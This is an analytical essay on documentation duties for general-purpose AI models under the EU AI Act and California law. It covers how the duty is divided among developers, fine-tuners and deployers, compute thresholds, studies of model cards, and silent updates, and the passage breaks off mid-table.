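The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Companies that didn't sign the transparency chapter still have to meet the requirements of the annexes, but can choose another way to show that they do.

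A signatory promises to keep a record and show it to certain readers, but doesn't have to be more open in public, so a citizen can't treat a signature as a sign of openness. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), which assesses models for the German public sector, counts a provider's signature as only one criterion and also checks what the provider has published against questions drawn from the Form.

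### Reasons to withhold information

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 made this kind of secrecy normal among the leading developers. Three years earlier, the company had published the size of GPT-3, the mixture of its training data and the computing power used. Its technical report on GPT-4 included many test scores but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such large models. It also planned a tier of sorts, in which third parties it chose would receive more details and advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

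The competitive argument for withholding information is strongest for the reasons behind a design. Suppose a developer tried nine ways of mixing its data that failed before it found one that worked. A rival that read the developer's explanation could skip those failures, which may have cost more than the final training run. The developer can't take the information back, and if every rival can copy such work for free, companies have less reason to pay for it.

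The argument is much weaker for basic facts about the finished model. The parameter count of a closed model has some commercial value, partly because customers could use it to estimate what the model costs to run and bargain over the price. But the law has little reason to protect a seller from well-informed customers. Most of these secrets also lose their value as better models appear. A developer could give the AI Office the exact figures at release and publish them two years later, when they would be more useful to researchers than to rivals.

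Part of OpenAI's safety argument was that if it explained exactly how to build a powerful model, more people could build one, and some of them would take fewer precautions. This is a serious reason to keep a training method confidential, but a poor reason to hide a model's known weaknesses or the languages in its data, because nobody could learn how to build the model from that information.

Privacy matters mainly when documentation includes examples. A developer that tested its model on real notes from hospital wards shouldn't publish those notes to show how the test worked. It could still disclose where the notes came from, how it removed names and what permission it had. A company can also disclose that it trains on its customers' chats without publishing them.

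Legal exposure can stop people from writing something down at all. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that staff may avoid recording possible harms for fear that outsiders will later see the record and use it against the company. They also found that some practitioners felt unqualified to guess how others would use their model, and some worried that a list of known problems would make readers think there were no others. Confidentiality helps with lawsuits by the public, but it can't remove the fear entirely, because the AI Office, the reader with the most access, can also fine the company.

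### The case for publishing

Supporters of publication can point first to the people left out. The Form has no column for the hospital, which depends on what B passes on. B may not be free to share much, because readers of the Form have to respect the provider's confidential information. The patient whose allergy went missing is one step further from the information. If A published the relevant facts, the hospital could read them without B's permission, and the patient's lawyer wouldn't need to know which authority to approach.

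Publication also helps the authorities. The AI Office has to give a purpose for each request, so it needs some reason to suspect a problem before it sees the documents. Outsiders often supply that reason by comparing companies and noticing what is missing. The AI Accountability Lab, for example, reported from the published training-data summaries that no provider had named the sites it crawled.

Fairness is another reason to publish the details. A large customer can demand them in its contract, while a small one has to accept the standard package. Publication is also simpler, because nobody has to decide which details each reader deserves, a decision that would often be wrong.

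### Do tiers settle the argument?

Tiered disclosure works fairly well for training compute. The AI Office needs a precise figure to tell whether a model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold, but the figure would change almost nobody else's decisions. Giving it to the AI Office and keeping it from rivals resolves most of the objections on both sides. Tiers also suit the reasons behind A's training design, which have high commercial value and are useful mainly to somebody investigating a particular problem.

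Tiered documentation works badly when the person who has to act on a fact is in a tier that doesn't receive it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their example is a recruitment tool that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The AI Act treats such tools as high-risk. The company that builds one must show that the tool meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, even if the company never trained or fine-tuned the underlying model.

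Punzi and colleagues argue that Annex XII and the Form don't give that company the information it needs. For example, the row on checks for bias has no box for the company, even though it is responsible for the recruitment tool. A national authority inspecting the tool can find out through the AI Office how the model's developer looked for bias in its data. The company could send a request and wait up to 14 days, but the developer might object that the answer is a trade secret. The argument is based on the legal texts and a simplified example, so it doesn't show how often a company would fail for lack of information. Even so, it seems clearly wrong for the inspector to know more about these checks than the company under inspection.

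Tiers also don't make the information more accurate. Many people could challenge a false statement in a public document, including former employees and rivals who know what is plausible, but only a handful read a confidential file, and perhaps no one does if the AI Office never asks for it.

Some of these problems are easy to fix without making everything public. The Form could give downstream providers the rows on languages, subjects and bias, add a row for test results, and let B share what it receives with its customers. Each provider could also publish a list of which rows it filled in and which it left blank. The AI Office and everyone else would then know what they could ask about, and the list would reveal no trade secrets.

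Part of the conflict would remain. No choice of column can satisfy both a novelist who wants to know whether A copied her book and a company that fears her lawsuit. In such cases somebody has to decide whose interest counts for more.

### Do people read the documentation?

All of this assumes that recipients will use the information, but there is little evidence that they do. In a 2024 review for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, Winecoff and Bogen collected 37 methods from an earlier review of methods relevant to EU regulation, its references, and suggestions from researchers and practitioners. Only eight of the methods came with evidence from practice, so they searched for independent studies and found another 13.

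About half of the 21 studies put practitioners in a controlled setting. Most of the others looked at how people work inside companies or at documents that developers had published. The review was not meant to be exhaustive.

Boyd's 2021 experiment comes closest to testing whether a datasheet changes what its reader does. Boyd gave 23 practitioners a scenario and a dataset, and gave some of them a description of the data too. Those with the description were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting. The others often noticed the problems once Boyd pressed them. Neither group was good at working out what to do next. The result is plausible, but 23 people are too few to establish it. It suggests that a datasheet can draw attention to a problem, and that a good question from a colleague may do the same.

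Readers without technical training do worse. Crisan and colleagues (2022) asked such readers to judge a model's risks from its documentation, and many could not identify the model's basic purpose. One participant expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching. Several studies in the review found that interactive documents, which let people try a model or open extra detail, made the model easier to understand.

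Practitioners often glance at a document and then meet the people who wrote it. This works well within one company, but it is much harder for B, which may never have spoken to anyone at A. The 14-day right to an answer could therefore be more useful than several rows of the Form.

Newer work has begun to compare formats directly. For *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each person read a short card about one of two supermarket systems and a full report about the other. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two raters, who didn't know which document the writer had used, scored the emails out of five.

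| Readers | Email score: report | Email score: card | Average time: report | Average time: card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| **Compliance experts** | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| **Public** | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The differences in email scores are large, and the experts gained as much as anyone. But two of the card's designers rated the emails, and they gave high marks to those that mentioned risks, data, benefits and safeguards, all of which the card sets out. The study didn't test whether people made better decisions. The systems were also imaginary. Each had only one use, so a card for a foundation model would have to leave out far more.

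Short documents also have drawbacks. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one but trusted the AI slightly less. Some compliance experts in Bogucka and colleagues' own study also wanted the fuller report for a thorough analysis. The obvious solution is to give readers a card that links to the report, as the card in their study did with a QR code.

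Studies that test documentation for foundation models with readers are still small. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports a study in which 23 developers and researchers in the United States, Australia and China compared documentation formats for language models, and describes the findings as preliminary.

### Do fuller cards bring more downloads?

A different approach is to watch what people do on Hugging Face. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) report in *What's documented in AI?* that fewer than half of the models there had a card in October 2022, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. This doesn't show that cards attract users, because the owner of a popular model has more reason to write one, so they ran an experiment to test whether cards have that effect.

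The researchers chose 42 popular models that had either no model card or one of at most 100 words. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote new cards of about 600 words, each of which took about 40 minutes. They added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the following week, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They used 92 similar models, whose cards they left unchanged, as a control group.

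In the batch of 16, downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 48%, while the control group showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group, so the new cards had no visible effect. Weighted by batch size, the average rise was about 12%, nearly all of it from the batch of 16.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the data for the control models covered the same holiday. It seems more likely that the samples were too small to give a steady answer, a possibility Liang and colleagues also acknowledge.

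*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), a much larger study, found the same association but didn't test its cause. It compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models on Hugging Face with the bottom 80%. The popular models' cards had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the others, and more often included code examples and links to papers. However, the two groups overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time. The study also left out models with fewer than two likes, which are the vast majority, so it describes differences among models that somebody had already noticed.

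Popularity is also a poor guide to quality. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested the 500 most downloaded models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The correlation between a model's download rank and its accuracy was weak at best, no higher than 0.27, and sometimes negative. Well-documented models tended to be popular, but about 80% of the cards lacked detail about the model, its training and its evaluation, and 96% gave no information about bias, risks and limitations. About 88% of model authors overstated their model's performance. Most of these are small models for a single task, so the figures may not hold for the largest developers, but they do show that even a careful reader of a card can be misinformed.

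Downloads are a poor measure of whether documentation works. Automated software accounts for some of them, and people can download a model without reading its documentation. A good card should also lead some readers to choose a different model. If A recorded that its model often omits allergies from summaries, and B chose another model as a result, the card would have worked even though A lost a download.

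A better experiment would test which model buyers choose. Researchers could give hospital buyers the documents for two models, one of which had a recorded weakness that made it unsuitable for ward notes. Some buyers would get B's columns of the Form, some a one-page card, and some the AI Office's full version. Researchers could then count how many buyers in each group avoided the unsuitable model and measure how long they took.

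## Dividing the duty among developers, modifiers and deployers

A hospital buyer can avoid an unsuitable model only if somebody has written down its weaknesses. In a chain of three or four organisations, each can easily assume that another will do it. The obvious candidates for the job are whoever has the information, whoever can produce it most cheaply, whoever controls the risk, and whoever makes money from the product.

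### Four principles and one biased model

For many facts, all four principles assign the duty to the same organisation. Company A knows how many tokens it trained on, can report the number with almost no effort, chose it, and profits from the model if it sells access. The principles conflict mostly over facts that nobody knows yet because finding them out requires a test.

Suppose the model that Company B fine-tuned on clinical text writes less detailed notes about pain when a patient speaks through an interpreter. The hospital has the notes that would reveal this pattern, though a single ward may see too few such patients to notice it. Companies A and B each have training data that explains part of it. If the duty to document the problem fell on everyone with relevant information, all three would share it, and in practice none of them may do it.

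It seems cheapest for A to test for this kind of bias. If a decent test costs €5,000 and 1,000 companies build on A's model, testing separately would cost them €5 million in total, whereas A could run the test once. But A can only test its own model, and the bias may have come from B's clinical text.

B has the most control over the risk, because it can retrain the model, change its instructions or stop selling the product. A can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Dividing the duty by profit would also assign it to B, and perhaps to the hospital, which saves doctors' time, while A may earn nothing from a free download. But the company that profits most may know very little about the product, since a reseller with a good sales team could earn more from it than B does without ever seeing a test result.

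The principles work better if each is used to answer a different question. Whoever learns a fact in the course of their work should record it. If establishing a fact requires a test, the duty should fall to whoever last changed what is being tested. Profit is a better guide to who should pay for this work than to who should do it.

In the interpreter example, A would test its original model and publish the prompts and grading rules. B would run the same test on its own version and report the difference, and the hospital would check a sample of its own notes. B wouldn't have to invent a test, and its customers could see whether fine-tuning had made the bias worse.

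Many modifiers are individuals who share their work for free. These individuals could have a much smaller duty, such as naming the parent model and the new data and listing the tests they did not run.

### What developers leave to others

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers based in the United States and the EU about documentation. Most fine-tune existing models, and two train foundation models. Nine also let the researchers analyse their published documents. The study describes uncertainty about what to document, how to measure it and who should do it.

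Developers were unsure what to document partly because they didn't hear from readers. One had carefully documented ethical considerations but never got any feedback on the section about bias. Others reported whatever was easy to measure. A developer of a model that handles images and text tested it for gender, race and age bias because the test was simple to run and other people used it. He left out hallucinations (made-up facts) because he rarely saw companies report them. Some developers withheld details of their training data because they feared legal trouble or helping competitors. Another asked why anyone would want to share their model's weaknesses.

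Developers who were willing to test their models often didn't know how. One, who makes a model for writing stories, found no good test of storytelling. He left standard test scores off his model card because he saw no use for mathematics questions in judging fiction. Another complained that some competitors reported only the more lenient of two scores on an instruction-following test. Several published general scores they didn't fully trust, to give users at least a first impression.

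Developers left it to others, both upstream and downstream, to document problems. One thought his model might treat men and women differently but did not report it. He reasoned that people already knew what was in the dataset and the original model, since both were public, and that somebody else was probably checking.

Some developers left users to check how well a model performed in their particular setting. A developer at a start-up tested models thoroughly for paying customers, but the documentation for the start-up's open models told users to check the quality again in their own application. Developers also made users responsible for appropriate use. One wanted a licence that freed him from responsibility for anything people did with his model, and another's team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card.

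Each of these decisions is defensible. The start-up is right that a general test can't show how a model will perform on a hospital ward. But if everyone in the middle of the chain reasons this way, the card will lack the information about bias and performance that a buyer wants.

The interviews can't show how common this is, because Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers, who may care more about documentation than most developers do. Ordinary practice could be worse. But the documents show that better work is possible. One team with support from its organisation had its model write CVs, dating profiles and accounts of a recent arrest for people in photographs, then compared the results by gender and race.

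To make the division of work clearer, Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms display "documenter profiles". The original developer might document the training data, a fine-tuner might report tests of safety and of performance in its field, and a deployer might update the list of intended and unintended uses. This is close to giving each test to whoever last changed the model. But a profile doesn't oblige anyone to do the work, and several interviewees said they lacked the training for safety tests. The original developer would also have to publish its own results so that the fine-tuner had something to compare with.

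### How the EU divides the work

The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Those who provide or use AI systems have other duties. The law firm CMS points out in *General-purpose AI models* that the model and the system can have different providers.

The AI Act sets no numerical threshold for general-purpose models, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. They normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. A's model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 63 times the threshold.

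The number is only a guide, and a model that does one narrow job is exempt. The European Commission gives the example of a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. A hospital's dictation software could therefore fall outside these rules, even though it can introduce mistakes into the same notes as B's product.

The provider of a model above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A's model is below this threshold. The platform that hosts A's model has none of these duties, because A remains the provider after uploading it.

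A can also shift the whole duty to B. Suppose A is an American company that first releases its model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU. If B builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the European Commission treats B as the model's provider. B would then have to document training data it has never seen. This rule makes somebody in Europe responsible and gives B a strong reason to choose another model, but it won't produce good documentation.

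B's duties as the provider of a system depend largely on whether the product counts as high-risk. The European Commission lists duties for high-risk systems, including managing risks, checking data quality, recording logs, arranging human oversight and giving deployers instructions for use. The hospital, as deployer, would have to follow those instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell B about serious incidents.

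None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, which might include B's if it counts as a medical device, start in August 2028.

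The delay happened partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the duties on high-risk systems are excessive and complains that the EU only postponed them. People who want the duties to stay complain instead that the developer's documentation duties are already enforceable, but the matching duties for the companies closest to patients and job applicants are not.

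Once the high-risk rules apply, the hospital could also take over B's role if it started using the note-drafting software to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and an organisation that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider. This follows the principle of control, since B could hardly have documented a use that the hospital invented.

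### Five trillion tokens

The AI Act also does not specify when a modifier becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical sign of such a change is that the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

For A's model, a third of 6.3 × 10^24 is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. By the usual formula, each token of further training takes 6 × 7 × 10^10 FLOP, or 4.2 × 10^11. B would cross the line at:

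2.1 × 10^24 ÷ 4.2 × 10^11 = 5 × 10^12 tokens

B would have to fine-tune the model on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. That is 5,000 times the 1 billion tokens in a set of 400,000 clinical notes of 2,500 tokens each. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission confirms that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold.

If B did cross it, its duty would cover only the change. B would document the new training and data, and have a copyright policy for that data. This limit is sensible because B can't describe A's work. But if A's model had been classed as a systemic-risk model, B would also take on the full set of safety duties for the modified model.

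B may not know its threshold, because the Model Documentation Form doesn't give it A's training compute. If a modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model. For B, that would lower the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion.

B could probably avoid this. It can read the parameter count from the file, and A's public summary gives more than 10 trillion tokens of text, so the threshold is at least about 3.3 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's servers might have neither number. But that company may not count as the modifier, because the European Commission suggests that control of the model's parameters may be an important factor.

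The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed one would be too lenient on people who modify small models, which take less computing to train on a given amount of new text than large ones do. A high threshold also spares thousands of small firms from paperwork. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach a third at present and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

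For very large models, though, the relative threshold of one third gives odd results. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier could add 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below that threshold, although this is nearly twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold for a new model. The Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

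A bigger problem is that very little computing can change a model's behaviour a lot. B's billion tokens are about one 15,000th of A's training, yet they could undo safeguards the hospital relies on. The AI Office's new 2026 document doesn't seem to have replaced the rule. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system.

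California's training-data law, AB 2013, covers modifiers who make a substantial change to a model, regardless of how much compute they used. This test is vaguer than a compute threshold, but it is closer to what a customer needs to know, which is whether the model now behaves differently.

### What A, B and the hospital must record

The table applies the AI Act to the example, assuming that A's licence is too restrictive for the open-source exemption and that B stays below the one-third threshold. Other laws, such as those on medical records, may require some of the same facts to be documented.

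| Fact | Who must record it in December 2026 | Who must record it once high-risk rules apply, if they cover B's product |
|---|---|---|
| **A's training data, design, computing and energy** | A | A |
| **Results of A's own tests** | A | A |
| **B's fine-tuning data** | Nobody | B |
| **B's standing instructions and filters** | Nobody | B |
| **How accurately B's product works** | Nobody | B |
| **How fine-tuning changed A's safeguards** | Nobody | Nobody, unless B's risk assessment calls for it |
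| **Logs of what the product did** | Nobody | B and the hospital, for the logs each controls |
| **Serious incidents** | Nobody | B and the hospital |
| **Instructions the hospital added** | Nobody | Probably nobody |
| **Mistakes that doctors correct before signing** | Nobody | Nobody, unless B's instructions ask for a count |
| **How many patients the notes concern** | Nobody | Nobody |

At present, an investigator trying to find out why a note omitted an allergy could count on the AI Act only for A's records, which would help only if the cause lay with A. B and the hospital may well keep useful records anyway, to satisfy customers or insurers, but the investigator couldn't count on that.

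The transparency rules that have applied since August 2026 don't help the patient much either. Deployers must disclose some kinds of AI-generated content, but for text the duty covers only what they publish to inform the public, not a private medical note.

Two of the missing facts would be easy to add. B could run A's published safety tests before and after fine-tuning, perhaps in a day or two, and report both scores. The hospital's software could count how often doctors add a drug or an allergy to a draft, without storing anything else about the patient. A buyer would want both facts about an ordinary product too, so recording them needn't wait until a product counts as high-risk.

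### Computing power as a trigger

Both the EU and California use training compute to decide which models need more documentation. A company can estimate compute before training starts, when it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. Compute is also a single number, and small firms can usually tell at once that they are far below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and so pose greater risks. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

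California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

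So the law probably doesn't require Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to publish transparency reports for most of this year's models. Some may be above the threshold, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of them. Anthropic publishes long system cards anyway, but another company could now build a model near the frontier and legally publish nothing by keeping its training compute just under 10^26 operations.

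The EU is better protected against this. Its threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Designation still requires someone to notice the model and test it.

Earlier researchers mostly worried that fixed thresholds would catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing behind AI models, also concluded that regulators would have to deal with many models or raise their thresholds over time. Kaplan also reports that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing went into Claude models. If they made the same mistake about other companies' models, such forecasts may be too high.

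As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed a fixed compute threshold, while more efficient methods let some of the best models stay below it. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

Training compute also doesn't measure what happens when people use a model. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that AI agents score higher on tests when they can use more compute on each task. The customer often decides how much to use, so B could get abilities out of A's model that A never saw in its own tests, which used less. A should therefore record the most compute per task it tested with, and B should test again if it uses much more.

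Compute seems most useful as a first filter for deciding which models carry the heaviest duties, such as outside tests of dangerous abilities. A regulator would also need the power to add models that are unusually capable or widely used. For modifiers, a rule based on the model's behaviour would work better. Anyone who sells a changed model would rerun a short set of the parent model's tests, and would have to document the changed model more fully if its safety results were much worse. A dishonest modifier could still skip the tests, but an outsider could often run them on the finished product, which is much easier than checking how much compute the modifier used.

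### What only hosts and deployers know

Some important facts appear only after release. Whoever runs a model on its own servers can see how many requests arrive and roughly what people ask for, while deployers see the results. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed what companies share about four kinds of post-release information: usage, effects on society, incidents and breaches of the rules, and user feedback.

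Companies collect a fair amount of this information and publish little of it. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers who run their own models generally monitor for abuse, but saw little evidence that they share summaries of the results. Developers offer feedback forms and e-mail addresses but seldom report what users told them. Anthropic's studies of how people use Claude were an early exception. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anybody tracks or shares usage of open models. Outside researchers, journalists and surveys supplied much of what the public knew about model use in general.

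This is partly due to the same uncertainty about responsibility that Tang and colleagues found among developers. Pratt and Tanjaya write that without agreed roles, organisations tend to resort to "finger-pointing". Privacy rules and contracts can also stop a company like B from passing on what it knows.

They suggest that deployers may be well placed to collect usage information, and that model providers may be better placed to combine and publish it. Rare errors are a good reason to combine reports. Suppose B's product omits a known allergy from one note in 20,000. A hospital that drafts 10,000 notes a month would see this about once every two months and might reasonably put it down to chance. If 50 such hospitals reported their cases to B, B would receive about 25 a month and could look for a pattern.

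This works only if the hospitals count the same thing. B could define the error, build the counter into its software and receive only monthly totals, so that no patient's note leaves the hospital. B would also need the number of notes drafted, because 25 errors in 500,000 notes and 25 errors in 5,000 call for very different responses.

A needs less information. If B finds that the omissions also occur in A's original model, B should tell A, because other companies have built on the same model. If they come only from B's fine-tuning, A can do little with the information. When A's model is open, A may not know that B exists, so it should at least publish an address for such reports and post confirmed problems alongside the model.

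Effects on society are much harder to assign. If a hospital's doctors spend less time on notes after it buys B's product, the cause could be the product, a new template or an unusually quiet winter. Pratt and Tanjaya acknowledge that such effects may not be traceable to a particular model. The hospital can record what changed and when, but requiring A to document its model's effect on doctors' working hours would mostly produce guesses. Researchers with access to records from many hospitals have a better chance of identifying that effect.

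### Contracts and job descriptions

Companies can fill some of these gaps by contract. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend agreements for sharing data after release, and *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, outlines contractual approaches for model providers and the companies that license their models. Once its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their component suppliers, specifying the information and help the providers need to comply.

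In the example, A could promise to give B its training compute figure and the prompts from its safety tests, and to let B pass relevant facts to customers. B could promise to run those tests on the fine-tuned model and give the hospital the results. In return, the hospital would send B monthly error counts and tell B when it changed its instructions to the model. These small promises would cover most of the facts that the law currently lets everyone ignore.

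Contracts suit details that vary from one product to the next, such as which errors to count. Companies can also change a contract much faster than legislators can change a law. But a contract can't change whom the law holds responsible. If B becomes the provider of a modified model, a clause that makes A write the documentation may get B some help or compensation, but the AI Office can still fine B.

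Contracts also reflect bargaining power, and B may have as little of it with A as a small clinic has with B. If A releases an open model, the licence is its only contract with most of the people who download it, and A has few ways to find out who ignores the terms. The patient isn't a party to any of these agreements. The law should therefore set the minimum and let contracts add to it.

Even when a company's duty is clear, someone inside the company has to carry it out. For systemic-risk models, the EU's Code of Practice asks providers to assign four kinds of responsibility, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership of risks, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company like B needs someone with time to rerun the tests after each change, who can delay a release if the results are missing, but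 it doesn't need four departments. One developer told Tang and colleagues that the section on risks was the only part of his model's card that the developers had not written. The organisation's ethics team had contacted them and helped to write it.

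## Keeping documentation accurate as models are updated and copied

Documentation that was correct at release can become wrong in two ways. The company that runs a model can change it without changing its name, so the old test results describe a version customers no longer use. Somebody can also download the model, alter it and post the result, while the documentation stays with the original.

### When a model changes behind its name

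Suppose Company B runs its note-drafting product on its own servers and the hospital connects to it over the internet. In March, B tests the product on 400 notes and it gets 88% right. In May, B replaces the model with a compressed copy that costs less to run. In June, it adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter notes. The product keeps its name, and the hospital still has the March results on file.

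Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied whether outsiders can find out about such changes. They define a silent update as one that materially affects how a system behaves for its users and isn't publicly disclosed. It may change the model's parameters, the filters, the system prompt, the databases the system searches, or the rules for choosing which model handles a request.

They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions about version names, change logs, safety reports and similar matters. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence, so small differences in rank mean little. The answers to single questions are more useful:

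| What an outsider can find | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| A public change log | 8 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented version that customers can stay on | 5 |
| A list of which version each short name currently points to | 2 |
| Change-log entries that flag safety-related changes | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
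| A way to verify that the model now running is the one tested | 0 |

Most change logs announce new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how an existing model behaves. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses, so a journalist who tests the chatbot can't tell whether business customers get the same model.

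Short names cause much of the confusion. DeepSeek's customers could request "deepseek-chat" for 19 months, and in that time the name referred to ten successive releases. Such names are convenient because customers get improvements without rewriting their software, but a company that has documented its product's accuracy should request a fixed version. Fixed versions are eventually withdrawn. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until September.

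A model's behavior can depend on its host as well as its version. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not. Hosts can also run the same open model at different numerical precisions, which can affect its answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI discloses the precision it uses.

### The chain of custody

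Abraham and Bucknall looked for a chain of custody, like the one police keep for evidence, between nine companies' safety reports and the models their customers use. They checked whether each company's latest report named a unique version of the model, whether customers could still reach that version, and whether the report gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. They found no complete chain at any of the companies.

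OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify how these correspond to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a version its business customers can request. Anthropic came closest to identifying the version it tested. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version, although some figures for dangerous abilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

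Even when the names match, customers have to trust that the company's servers are running the model it names. Abraham and Bucknall argue that companies could do better, and point to Replicate, a host that identifies each version by a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single one of Company A's 70 billion parameters would produce a completely different code. But if the model runs on someone else's machine, customers also have to trust the host to give the right hash. An outsider can check it only by downloading the file and repeating the calculation, which is impossible for a closed model.

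The zero in the table's last row therefore reflects a very demanding standard. The eight companies whose safety reports don't name the exact version tested have less excuse, because they could add it in one line.

Outsiders could also catch changes by running the same tests every month, but six of the nine companies have terms that may prevent this. Cohere, the second-highest scorer, forbids benchmarking. The other five forbid certain competitive uses, and it is unclear whether these include an academic's test. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

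### When a change requires a new document

A hash shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters. B's compressed model has a new hash even if its answers are nearly identical. The new line in the system prompt could lead the product to leave an allergy out of a note, yet the model's hash stays the same. B therefore needs a change log and a version number for the whole product, including the model, the prompt and the filters. The log's June entry should give the date, the exact words B added, the tests it repeated, and any statements in the March document that are no longer true.

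Laws usually use a single adjective to describe the changes that require new documentation. California's SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and other rules refer to "material" or "significant" changes. B could honestly regard its request for shorter notes as a matter of style, and the hospital might call it material only after a patient had been harmed. The company that makes the change also decides whether it counts, so doubtful cases will tend to go unreported. The EU's one-third rule for modifiers is more exact, but it is based on computing power, so it doesn't cover rewriting a prompt, which uses none.

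Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the adjectives with three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Test scores or refusals shift past a set threshold, or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the model again in full |
| **Drift** | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a set threshold | Update the documentation |
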